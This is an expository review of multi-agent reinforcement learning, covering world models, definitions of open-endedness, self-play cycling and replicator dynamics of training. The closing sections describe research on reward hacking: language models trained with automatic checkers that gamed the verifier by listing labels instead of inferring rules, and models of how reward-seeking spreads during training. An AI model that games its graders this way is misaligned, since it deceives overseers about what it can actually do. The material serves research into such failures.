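# Open-ended world modelling and emergent behaviour in multi-agent learning systems

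## World models, open-ended environments and emergent behaviour: the basic ideas

Multi-agent learning is a branch of machine learning in which several computer programs, called agents, learn in the same environment at the same time. They may be players in a video game, robots in a warehouse, trading algorithms in a market, or language models that pass messages to one another. Each agent is part of the others' environment, so that environment keeps changing as long as any of them is still learning. Agents in this position often develop behaviour that their designers never asked for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a well-known case in which agents playing a simple game of hide-and-seek learned to use tools and coordinate with one another. The field studies how such behaviour arises and how far researchers can predict it or detect it early.

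### Learning from reward, alone and in company

Most of this work rests on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a score. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the cycle. At each moment the environment is in some state: in a driving game, the position and speed of every car. The agent receives an observation, which may reveal the whole state or only part of it, and chooses an action. The environment then passes into a new state, and a reward, a single number, rates the step. The rule that takes the agent from observations to actions is its policy. This is usually a neural network, and it normally assigns a probability to each possible action. To learn is to adjust the policy $\pi$ so as to raise the expected sum of rewards from the starting state $s_0$:

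$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the average is over the randomness in both the policy and the environment.

The designer writes the reward function $R$, and the agent learns the policy. A reward for reaching the far side of a room does not specify the route or what the agent does to the furniture on the way. Much of the behaviour that surprises people arises from what the reward leaves unspecified.

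The standard description of an environment with several agents is a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In each round, as *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it, all the agents act at once, and the current state and their combined actions determine the next state and each agent's reward. The rewards may be identical (as in a team), directly opposed (as in chess) or partly overlapping. In every case, the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the others.

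Murphy illustrates the point with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can stay on course or leave the road. If both stay, each gets 0. If both leave, each gets 6. If only one stays, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. A driver's best action therefore depends on how often the opponent stays. Staying has the higher expected reward if the opponent stays less than a third of the time, and leaving does if the opponent stays more often than that.

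### World models

A world model is whatever an agent or system has learned that lets it predict how its environment will change, given the actions taken. People use the term loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and says that even a policy can count as containing a model of the world.

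A world model is explicit when it is a separate predictor. The simplest version takes the agent's past observations and actions, along with a possible next action, and returns a probability for each possible next observation. Engineers train it on recorded sequences of observations and actions. An agent can then plan by running several candidate sequences of actions through the predictor, taking the first action of the best one, observing the result, and planning again. The predictor can also generate artificial experience for training a policy, which is called training in imagination. Both uses depend on the predictor's accuracy, which Zhu notes is a particular concern for sequences of events unlike those in the training data.

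Many successful agents have no separate world model. Training adjusts their policy directly, and any knowledge of how the world works is held within the policy as an implicit world model. A policy that reliably catches balls must in some form encode where balls go, even if no part of the network outputs a trajectory. Language models are a less obvious case. Their basic training is to predict the next fragment of text, but the text describes many events, actions and consequences, so, as Zhu points out, this training can also teach a model what tends to follow from what. Whether every sufficiently capable agent must have a world model is a theoretical question.

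In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next, to predict future states so that agents could train on the predictions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea with agents that learned to drive virtual cars and play video games inside simulations generated by the system itself.

### What makes an environment open-ended

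Agents eventually stop learning from most training environments. Samvelyan (2025), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, calls the point at which this happens a "learning wall". An agent that trains on one Atari game, for example, finds a good policy, its score levels off, and it learns nothing more from the game. The same happens to teams of agents trained on a fixed set of StarCraft battles.

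An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines the idea formally and illustrates it with a system that keeps producing new aircraft designs. A mouse would find the designs new but could learn nothing from them, while a vastly knowledgeable alien could understand every design but would find none of them new. The system is open-ended only for an observer in between, such as an aerospace engineering student.

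A system may also be open-ended for a while and then stop. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated three-dimensional world with about 25 billion possible task variants. Its gains in new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because the richness of the tasks and the size of the network were limited. A claim that a system is open-ended is therefore best understood as applying to a particular time span.

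Designers can keep an environment new by generating worlds automatically, with the walls or monsters in different places each time, or by including other learners. Samvelyan stresses that a generated layout is fixed before play begins, whereas a co-player changes in response to what the agent does. When one agent finds a weakness in another, the other has to fix it, which gives the first a new problem. A sequence of problems that learning agents set one another by adapting is called an autocurriculum. Self-play is the purest way to produce one, since the agent learns against copies or earlier versions of itself and so always has an opponent of about its own strength. Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo, the Go program that learned largely through self-play, open-ended with respect to human players, who can learn from its games and still lose to the policies it finds next.

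However, opponents that learn do not guarantee novelty. Two simple learners playing rock-paper-scissors may cycle through the same three moves indefinitely, and an observer will soon have seen everything they do.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

Writers use "emergent behaviour" in two senses and often switch between them without saying so. The first is behaviour that was not specified by the reward, the rules or the designers. The second is behaviour of a whole system that examining its parts one at a time would not reveal.

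A small example shows that the two can occur separately. Two warehouse robots have to swap ends of a building repeatedly through two narrow aisles. Suppose the designer programs them to share a coin toss before each trip: on heads the first robot takes the left aisle and the second takes the right, and on tails the reverse. Anyone watching only one robot sees it take the left aisle about half the time, in no particular order, and learns nothing about collisions. Comparing the two logs shows that the robots never share an aisle. The designer intended this pattern, but it is a property of the pair that neither log contains on its own. Now suppose there is only one robot and no coin, and the robot is trained with a reward for quick trips. It discovers that it can save time by driving through a stack of empty boxes. Nobody specified this behaviour, but it involves no group, and the robot's own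 log shows all of it.

The two can also coincide. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, built two small grid worlds to show how. In one of them, two agents start on either side of a bottleneck and each has to reach a target beyond it, in opposite directions. Every step costs 1 point and a target earns 50. The learning agents observe only their own position and that of the nearest target, never each other. The experimenters trained them separately and then ran them together, much as a factory might combine machines from different vendors. In both worlds the pairs did noticeably worse than the separate solutions promised, and the same happened with agents that planned their routes by calculation instead of learning them. Altmann and colleagues put the matter as an inequality. Let $F$ stand for a specification that a behaviour either meets or fails;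 then there is emergence when

$$F(\pi_1 \otimes \dots \otimes \pi_N) \neq F(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge F(\pi_N)$$

that is, when the verdict on the agents acting together differs from the verdict that all of them pass alone. The fault in the grid worlds lay in the way the designers had divided a shared task into individual ones.

Whole-versus-parts emergence does not have to be surprising. *Complexity and Philosophy* observes that when interactions are regular enough, as between the molecules of a crystal or a gas, an outsider may well be able to predict the overall pattern. Engineers even aim for such patterns. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* mentions a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that build large structures without central coordination, as their designers intended.

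In hide-and-seek, individual agents learned to use tools under pressure from their opponents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes this from goals or abilities that belong only to a collective. In early 2025, it reported no known example of collective agency among advanced agents, such as those built on language models. Treating the first kind of result as proof of the second therefore greatly overstates the case for collective agency. It helps to use "emergent behaviour" for what nobody specified, and "synergy", which researchers have ways to measure, for information about an outcome that is available only from several agents taken together.

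### Why predictions go out of date

Prediction, action and emergence meet in a loop. Take two agents, and let the other one's policy be $\rho$, so that $\rho(b \mid s)$ is the probability that it does $b$ in state $s$. If the rules of the game lead from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$, then what our agent experiences after its own action $a$ is the average

$$P_\rho(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \rho(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

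A world model that an agent learns from its own experience is a model of $P_\rho$, so it reflects the other agent's behaviour as well as the rules $P$. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that as long as the other agents keep their policies fixed, they are effectively part of the environment, and the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. When the others learn, $\rho$ changes, and so does $P_\rho$, even though $P$ stays the same. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the environment each learner then faces "a moving target".

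An agent's own behaviour helps change the behaviour it is trying to predict. In the earlier game of Chicken, suppose each driver has learned from experience that the other leaves the road nine times in ten. Staying then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 points, and leaving has one of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6. Both learners therefore shift towards staying, and if they shift all the way, they crash and get nothing. Each driver's forecast was accurate when it was formed but became false because both drivers acted on their forecasts. After enough crashes, both learn that the other stays and switch to leaving, which makes staying attractive again.

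Real learning rules take smaller steps and may converge, but this is not guaranteed in general. In the simplest approach, independent learning, each agent runs a single-agent method and treats the others as part of its environment. Murphy reports that even with two players and two actions, agents that follow the gradient of their own reward do not always converge. When they do, they reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. A modified rule that learns slowly when winning and quickly when losing guarantees convergence in that setting. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, is guaranteed to find the best policy for a single agent under modest conditions, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a proof that it can cycle when several agents with partly conflicting interests use it. The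 same loop that drives an autocurriculum to new skills can therefore also produce endless repetition, and the outcome cannot be predicted from the loop alone.

Agents can keep adapting to one another even when their neural networks are frozen. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. They see a growing role for learning while the model is in use. An agent that reads its notes on how another agent behaved last time can change its own behaviour without changing its weights, and the other agent may be doing the same.

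### Kinds of evidence

Different methods address different parts of this loop. Researchers can prove mathematically what must happen under stated assumptions, such as which tendencies training will make more common, but real systems may not satisfy those assumptions. Experiments in hand-built worlds are the best way to find out what causes a behaviour, because the experimenter can change one rule and run everything again. With worlds generated during training, researchers can test whether agents cope with situations that nobody designed. When a learned model supplies the world, they can test whether a predictor can stand in for an environment that contains other agents.

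Experiments with groups of language models test whether any of this carries over to the agents that companies now deploy. Observing populations that run for weeks, or that trade and work in the real economy, shows what happens at full scale, but there is usually no second run for comparison, so causes are hard to identify. Measurement studies examine whether a group is doing more than the sum of its members, and monitoring research examines whether an operator could spot a change in a running group and trace it to its source. The test for forecasting is the hardest, because someone must write down what a group of agents will do before it runs and then compare that prediction with what happens.

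## Theory: when a system is open-ended and when an agent must have a world model

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. The observer watches the system produce a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$, which might be aircraft designs, scientific papers or successive versions of a Go-playing policy. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer uses a statistical model to predict any later artifact $X_T$. The loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures the error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if its output is both novel and learnable.

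### Novelty, learnability and two televisions

The novelty condition is

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment $t$ and pick any future artifact. Somewhere beyond it comes another that is harder to predict. The learnability condition is

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

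For a fixed artifact, the observer's expected error decreases as the observer sees more of the history.

Hughes and colleagues use two noisy televisions to show why they need both conditions. The first shows uniform random noise. A viewer gradually learns the statistics of the noise, but after that no later frame is any harder to predict than an earlier one, so novelty fails. With the second television, someone keeps switching to a new channel whose statistics are arbitrary. Each switch can surprise the viewer, but the old channels hold no clue to the next one, so learnability fails. (Read to the letter, the novelty formula asks for more than a surprise at each switch, because the expected error must keep rising.)

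Some dull systems still satisfy the definition. One example is a point that moves one step left or right at each tick, depending on a coin toss, watched by an observer who predicts that it will stay where it is. The average squared error of a prediction made at time $t$ about time $T$ is exactly $T-t$. This grows with $T$ and shrinks as $t$ approaches $T$, so the point is open-ended for this observer. The definition can be defended on the grounds that the loss is meant to capture what the observer finds interesting, and an observer with no interest in the point's position would choose a different loss. The loss may not be tailored to the system after the fact, but the choice is otherwise free, and whether a system counts as open-ended depends a good deal on it.

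### The observer and the time horizon

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle who knows perfect play in Go and judges each new version of AlphaZero, a self-play program, by its win rate against perfect play. No version is ever novel to the oracle. An average human player, however, eventually finds the program's style too strange to learn from.

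Whether a system stays open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles may find them open-ended for a long time, but if they forget what a derivative is, the article on the chain rule becomes harder again and learnability no longer holds. Hughes and colleagues therefore add a time horizon $\tau$ to the definition and call a system finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions up to $\tau$. In the earlier example of AdA, $\tau$ is about a month.

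Although open-endedness depends on the observer, the loss and the horizon, researchers can measure it once these are fixed, for example by testing how well people predict a system's next products. *ROTATE* (2025), which describes a way to train agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, analyses its own training process in these terms.

A system judged open-ended can keep producing new and instructive policies and still have serious weaknesses in its play. Hughes and colleagues point out that other researchers found simple strategies that even amateurs could learn and that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero.

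### Rival definitions

In *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution through the Artificial Life World of Chromaria*, Soros and Stanley (2014) proposed four necessary conditions for evolution in a simulated world to keep going. Individuals must meet some non-trivial criterion before they can reproduce. New individuals must create new ways of meeting it, as trees did by providing food for giraffes. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world. The simulation's way of representing individuals must not limit their size or complexity.

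In Chromaria, coloured creatures reproduce only if they find a place that matches their own colouring, and each creature that settles changes the colours available to the next. When Soros and Stanley removed one of their four conditions, evolution in Chromaria stagnated. This suggests that the condition is necessary in that world, but they left open whether the four together are sufficient. Their list is more useful to a designer than the observer-based definition because it describes what to build. The second condition is close to an autocurriculum.

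In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier definitions include too many properties, such as autonomy, intrinsic motivation or the ability to abstract. They require only that, at any time, something is still to come that the observer will consider new. Under this definition, a television showing static is open-ended to an observer who considers every unfamiliar pattern new. Hughes and colleagues tie novelty to prediction error and add a learnability requirement to exclude such cases.

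A more recent objection is that neither condition has anything to do with getting better at a task. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, point out that an agent could produce novel and learnable policies forever without acquiring any information that improves its performance. They work with bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks an option with an unknown average reward and its choices never change the options. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about the environment, $A$ for the chosen option and $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for its average reward. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level $\rho$ is then

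$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ \ge\ \rho} I(\theta;A)$$

which is the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to earn $\rho$ on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent's average bit-equivalent can grow in proportion to time.

Most familiar bandits fail this test. With eight options, three bits are enough to identify the best one, so the useful information can never exceed three bits. Zhu and Van Roy constructed a bandit that passes. It has infinitely many switches, each with a hidden payoff that averages −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent may turn on any finite number of them. About 16% of the switches have a positive payoff. Turning on an unknown switch loses a point on average, whereas an agent that knows the payoff before deciding gains about 0.08 points on average, and there is always another switch to learn about.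 An agent that studies a fixed number of switches can improve only up to a limit, and one that tries to study them all at once suffers unlimited losses, so the agent must gradually increase the number it studies.

This definition is better for someone who cares about growing competence, but so far it covers only bandits. Zhu and Van Roy leave changing environments to future work, and an environment with other learners changes as they learn. The definition of Hughes and colleagues therefore remains more usable for multi-agent systems.

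### Why a competent agent must contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long-term goals must have a world model. Anyone with access to the agent's policy can work out approximately how its environment behaves. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent agents need no world model, because the world itself serves as the best one.

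The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 made a similar-sounding claim. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller acts deterministically, and that such a controller might take the same action in every state. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues defend the idea differently, by proving that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having and updating beliefs about its environment. But the observer supplies this model, which may be trivial, whereas Richens and colleagues recover the environment's actual probabilities.

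Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, it sees the state in full, and the transition probabilities never change. Its policy is deterministic. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the door, then push it, then return", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent must satisfy a regret bound for every goal $\psi$ of depth up to $n$:

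$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

With $\delta = 0$ the agent is perfect. With $\delta = 0.5$ it succeeds at least half as often as the best possible policy.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's environment contains a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes, and that we know the robot's policy but not this figure. We give the robot a choice of two goals, and its first move shows which one it chose. It can turn left and then have the door open at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or turn right and then have it open more than $k$ times in ten pushes.

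For $k=6$, the first goal has a probability of 0.35 and the second 0.65, so a perfect robot turns right. For $k=7$, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so it turns left. Dividing this switching point, 7, by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.7. We only need the robot's first move under each goal, so it never has to touch the door. With $\delta=0.5$, it may choose wrongly at $k=6$ or $k=7$, but not at 5 or 8, where one goal is far more likely than the other. The estimate then falls between 0.6 and 0.8.

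In general, $N$ attempts require a goal of depth $2N+1$. If $p$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat p$ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat p - p| \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door, with $p=0.7$, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| Goal depth $n$ | Perfect agent ($\delta=0$) | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
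| 101 | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.20 |
| 1001 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.065 |

An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must therefore still contain a good model if it maintains this rate for very long goals. But for a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, a depth of 101 and $\delta=0.1$, the error bound is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so a highly competent agent can still have no useful estimate of the probability of a rare accident.

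Real agents rarely satisfy a guarantee that covers every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and all of them failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover a model, at least in small worlds. The theorem shows that the policy contains the information needed to recover the model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

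### Agents that look one step ahead

The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. To maximize its chance of reaching a state on the next move, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to lead there, not whether that action works 90% or 20% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for all such goals, its policy places no useful bound on any transition probability. Similarly, in a single round of Chicken, an agent usually needs only a rough idea of how often the opponent stays.

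Success at short tasks is not evidence of a world model. Agents that respond only to the immediate situation may coordinate well even if none of them has information about where the group is heading.

### Randomness and hidden conditions

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents that randomise, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a fair coin would always reach at least half the best success rate, yet its choices would carry no information. Cifuentes also showed that choices between two sequences of sub-goals are enough to recover the model, whereas the original proof used goals that combine a great many sequences.

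The second extension, to environments that the agent sees only in part, is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states and moving at random achieves them as well as any other strategy. The agent can reach a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if the agent is penalised for being slow, and that it does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe.

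*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to that of an agent with an unfamiliar partner. A hidden condition affects how the environment behaves, and the agent has to infer it from experience. Suppose a robot meets another in a corridor, and some robots always keep left while others always keep right. The corridor looks the same in both cases, but the correct move differs. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that does well in both cases must reach that point with different memory contents in each case.

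They also give a minimum for how much the agent's memory must differ between the two cases. Suppose the agent always reaches the corridor, a wrong move there loses 10 points, which discounting for delay reduces to 8, and the agent's overall score is within 1 point of the best possible in both cases. The two distributions of memory contents must then differ by at least $1 - \tfrac18 - \tfrac18 = 0.75$, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If the memory also holds enough to predict the value of suitable test goals, the environment's local dynamics can be decoded from it. However, these results assume that the hidden condition stays the same throughout an episode, so they allow for an unknown partner but not one that learns during the episode.

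### When the other agents learn too

If the other agents follow fixed policies that depend only on the current state, the theorem of Richens and colleagues applies unchanged. It then recovers $P_\rho$, which combines the environment's rules with the other agents' behaviour. A competent agent must therefore model the other agents' effects, but it need not be able to distinguish them from those of the environment. For example, a door may open on 70% of a robot's pushes because the latch sticks, or because another robot leans on it 30% of the time. The robot's policy can be the same in both cases, but replacing the other robot would make its model wrong only in the second.

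Distinguishing the two requires causal knowledge. From this theorem and an earlier one about agents that adapt to changed environments, Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. In a multi-agent system, a new partner counts as a new environment for the agent.

Once the other robot learns, there is no longer a single probability to recover. Suppose it learns to keep clear, so that the chance of the door opening rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 over 400 pushes. A perfect agent's bets would reveal the average, 0.7, to within about 0.02, but by the end the true figure is 0.9. Over the first 100 pushes, the estimate could be off by about 0.05, but the average is also only about 0.05 away from the latest value. Longer goals always make the model more accurate in a fixed world, but when other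 agents are learning, they give a more precise estimate of an average that is going out of date.

One possible fix is to treat the other agents' memories and network weights as part of the state. The rules of this larger world stay fixed, but other assumptions then fail. The agent cannot see the other agents' weights, and some states usually cannot be reached from others, since a partner that has learned to distrust the agent may never return to its earlier state. Cifuentes's extension does not help much, because it still requires every state to be reachable and would require goals such as putting a competitor's network into a particular configuration. No version of the theorem appears to exist yet for several agents that learn at the same time.

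The definition of open-endedness better describes an agent among other learners. The agent is the observer, and novelty means that a model it freezes today will predict what comes later less and less accurately. Learnability means that continued observation improves its predictions. In a world with fixed rules, by contrast, only chance can surprise an agent that has learned all the transition probabilities. This suggests that a competent agent among learners needs a way to revise its model more than it needs any particular model, though nobody has proved this.

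Modelling how other agents learn raises a further problem, since they may be modelling the agent in turn. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) formalises this regress and uses statistical techniques and approximate solutions to keep it computable. Modelling others is also not always an advantage. *Theory of Mind and Optimistic Beliefs Emerge in a Sequential Dilemma* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2026) simulates a population facing a dilemma with growing rewards, where strategies that infer others' beliefs and intentions compete with strategies that do not. The strategies that make these inferences came to prevail only when the agents were imperfectly rational and uncertain about higher future gains.

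## Theory: which behaviours training makes more common

Many different policies can earn about the same reward, even among agents that all contain a good model of their world. Which one an agent ends up with depends on what training makes more common. The basic mathematics comes from evolutionary biology. Let $x$ be the share of a population that has some trait (a recognisable tendency, such as cooperating), $f$ the average score of those that have it, and $\bar f$ the average score of the whole population. If individuals leave copies in proportion to their scores, the share in the next round is

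$$x' = x\,\frac{f}{\bar f}$$

This is the replicator equation. Suppose 10% of a population has a trait and scores 0.6 on average, while the other 90% score 0.5. The population average is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the trait's new share is 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.51, or about 11.8%. Each round multiplies the odds of having the trait by 1.2. If the scores stay the same, more than half the population has it by the 13th round and more than 90% by the 25th. A trait that starts in one individual in a thousand reaches half the population by the 38th round.

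The equation has no term for what the designer wanted, so a trait spreads if those that have it score higher, for whatever reason. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes a case in language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker marks each answer. The models had to work out a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the labels were correct, so the models stopped looking for rules and listed each train's label instead.

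A single network is not a population, but it gives every possible output a probability, and these probabilities behave much like shares. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation of the replicator type for language models under RLVR. Apart from noise, an output's probability changes in proportion to its current probability times a fitness $f_i$. Without a correction factor, this fitness is

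$$f_i = \sum_j \pi(j)\,K_{ij}\,A_j$$

where $\pi(j)$ is the probability of output $j$, $A_j$ is how much better than average it scored, and $K_{ij}$ is how strongly an update on $j$ carries over to $i$. The last factor has no counterpart in the simple equation. It means that an output can become more common because it resembles other outputs that scored well, including answers to different prompts, and so a habit can spread without earning anything itself.

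### Why self-play can go round in circles

In self-play, an agent's score depends on its opponents, so scores shift as the population does. Suppose 50% of a population plays rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Paper scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average, rock −0.1 and scissors −0.2. Paper therefore spreads, which raises the score of scissors, then rock, then paper again. When scores can be negative, theorists use the continuous form of the replicator equation, $dx/dt = x(f - \bar f)$, where $x$ is a behaviour's share of the population, $f$ is its score and $\bar f$ is the average score. Under this rule the product of the three shares never changes, so the population circles the even mixture without converging to it, and with finite steps the circles widen.

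A single agent that repeatedly trains until it beats its latest version cycles more abruptly. If version 1 always plays rock, then version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors and version 4 plays rock again. Each version wins every game against the one before, so a chart of these win rates would look like unbroken progress, even though version 4 is identical to version 1.

### Separating progress from cycling

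A fuller record of who beats whom exposes the problem. Add a beginner who always shows a hand too late and loses to everyone:

| | Beginner | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Rock | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Paper | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

If each player's average is used as a rating, the difference between two ratings predicts the result of their match. For rock against the beginner, the prediction is 0.25 − (−0.75) = 1, which is correct. For rock against paper it is 0, but the true result is −1. The part of the results that ratings explain is called transitive, and the rest is called cyclic. In this example, learning to beat the beginner is real improvement, while switching among the other three players is cycling.

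Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any two-player zero-sum game between agents with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks, can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play suits the transitive part, where beating the latest version means getting better in general, but the cyclic part may have no best agent.

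Averages also depend on which players are in the table. If a second rock player joins, paper's average rises to 0.4, rock's falls to 0.2 and scissors' to 0, although no player's skill has changed. Balduzzi and colleagues use the table's Nash equilibrium as a stand-in for the best agent. This is the mixture of players that no opponent can beat on average. It still gives scissors and paper a third each, and the two rock players a third between them.

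They also replace the search for a best agent with the aim of enlarging what they call a gamescape. Each agent's row of results is a point in space, and the gamescape is the shape these points span. In a purely transitive game, all the points lie on one line, and progress means moving along it. The rows of rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in which no corner is ahead of the others. Enlarging such a shape means finding agents that win and lose in new ways.

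Methods that keep a population of past opponents put this into practice. A common one, policy-space response oracles, computes the equilibrium mixture of all the agents so far, trains a new agent to beat that mixture, and adds it to the population. Starting from rock, it adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the mixture is now all paper, and the next agent plays scissors. Self-play would produce the same sequence but then return to rock. Here, the mixture becomes one third each of rock, paper and scissors, which no new agent can beat, so the process stops.

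Training against a population can still go round in cycles if the population is too small to cover them. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) describes a game as a top whose height is skill and whose width is the amount of cycling among players of similar skill. The top is narrow near perfect play and wide at middling skill, where many styles beat one another in very long cycles. *A-PSRO* (2023), which proposes another method of this family, notes that algorithms that follow the gradient of their own score often get stuck in the cyclic part. An autocurriculum such as the one in hide-and-seek is therefore evidence of growing skill only if later agents also do well against opponents from much earlier in training.

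### Splitting a change in a trait into its causes

Knowing that a trait has spread does not tell anyone why. Evolutionary theorists approach this with an identity due to George Price, which *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) applies to the cultural evolution of behavioural strategies:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \langle w\,\Delta z\rangle$$

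Let $z$ be 1 for an individual with the trait and 0 for one without, and let $w$ be the individual's score divided by the population average. The first term is selection, which is positive when individuals with the trait tend to score higher. In the example at the start of this section, it equals the whole gain of 1.8 percentage points. The second term is transmission, the change that occurs during copying. If one in twenty copies loses the trait, transmission reduces the gain by 0.6 points, and the share rises only to 11.2%. A designer could stop selection for a trait by changing the reward, but that would not stop a trait that spreads through faulty copying.

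In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for the same kind of question about AI models. It quantifies the training pressures that make a model's trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified it empirically across training pipelines and models. They aim to find the pressures behind misaligned traits, so that developers can treat the cause instead of the symptom. They also want to replace verbal arguments about what training favours with measurements that both sides can check.

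The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments over tricks that work in only one. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because a model can consider what the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will score highly whether the task is coding, an essay or a puzzle.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

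An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, gives a simple mechanism that would produce this effect. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. If $p$ is the probability of the first kind, $a$ its average reward and $b$ the average reward of the second kind, then the expected reward in one environment is

$$J = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Training raises $p$ as long as $a$ is greater than $b$. It also raises $a$ and $b$, each in proportion to how often the model practises it. At the start $p$ is tiny, so nearly all the practice goes to $b$, the "local skill" of doing this particular task without thinking about reward. Both skills have the same ceiling, so in a single environment the local skill may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common, and training then stops favouring reward-seeking.

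Training in more environments favours reward-seeking if the habit of reasoning about reward transfers between environments and local skills do not. Every environment then reinforces the same habit, while each local skill is reinforced only in its own environment. *Physics of RL* finds that the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to outcompete local skills rises as the initial $p$ falls, and that the relationship is nearly linear on a log-log plot.

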